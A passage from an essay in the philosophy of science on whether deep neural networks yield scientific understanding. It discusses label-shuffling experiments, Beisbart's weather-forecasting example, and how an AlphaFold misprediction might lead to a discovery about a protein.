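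Their main objection is that researchers don't fully understand why networks work on new data. In one experiment, networks learned their training images perfectly even after researchers shuffled the labels at random. Networks are therefore flexible enough to memorize their training data, yet when trained with the correct labels they also do well on images they have never seen. As long as people cannot explain this success, a network may be right for the wrong reasons.

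Sullivan could classify a network that is right for the wrong reasons as a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that one must first know which features the network uses, which requires knowledge about the network. The X-ray study supports them, because its researchers needed to know about both the networks and hospitals to explain the errors.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, suggests that part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". He argues that people can understand why something happens from a network's output alone only if the network contains an explanation that they have reason to accept and can reason with. His example is networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers built in almost no meteorology. A forecaster who sees such a network correctly predict a storm does not learn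 why it happened, because she doesn't know whether the network contains an explanation. If the network wrongly predicts a storm, she has no explanation to reject. Beisbart agrees that scientists can use networks to gather information that helps them explain the weather in other ways.

### Does containing an error teach anything?

A laboratory that rejects a wrong prediction prevents harm, but the network will make the same prediction again. To correct the network, someone has to retrain it with the rejected case included or change it in another way. If the laboratory keeps a record of rejected predictions, it can also look for what they have in common, which can help it anticipate further failures.

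The check also provides a fact about the target, such as a protein's true shape, but the experiment would have provided it without the network. As with Mercury's orbit, the error adds something only if people had good reason to expect a correct prediction. Suppose AlphaFold confidently predicts the shape of a protein whose domains closely resemble many known ones, but a biologist's crystal shows a different shape. The crystal also contains a small molecule attached to the protein, which AlphaFold did not take into account. She suspects that the molecule changes the protein's shape, so she determines the structure again without it. If the new structure matches the prediction, AlphaFold's error has led her to a discovery about the protein. If it doesn't, she is back to Duhem's problem, with AlphaFold as one possible source of the mismatch.
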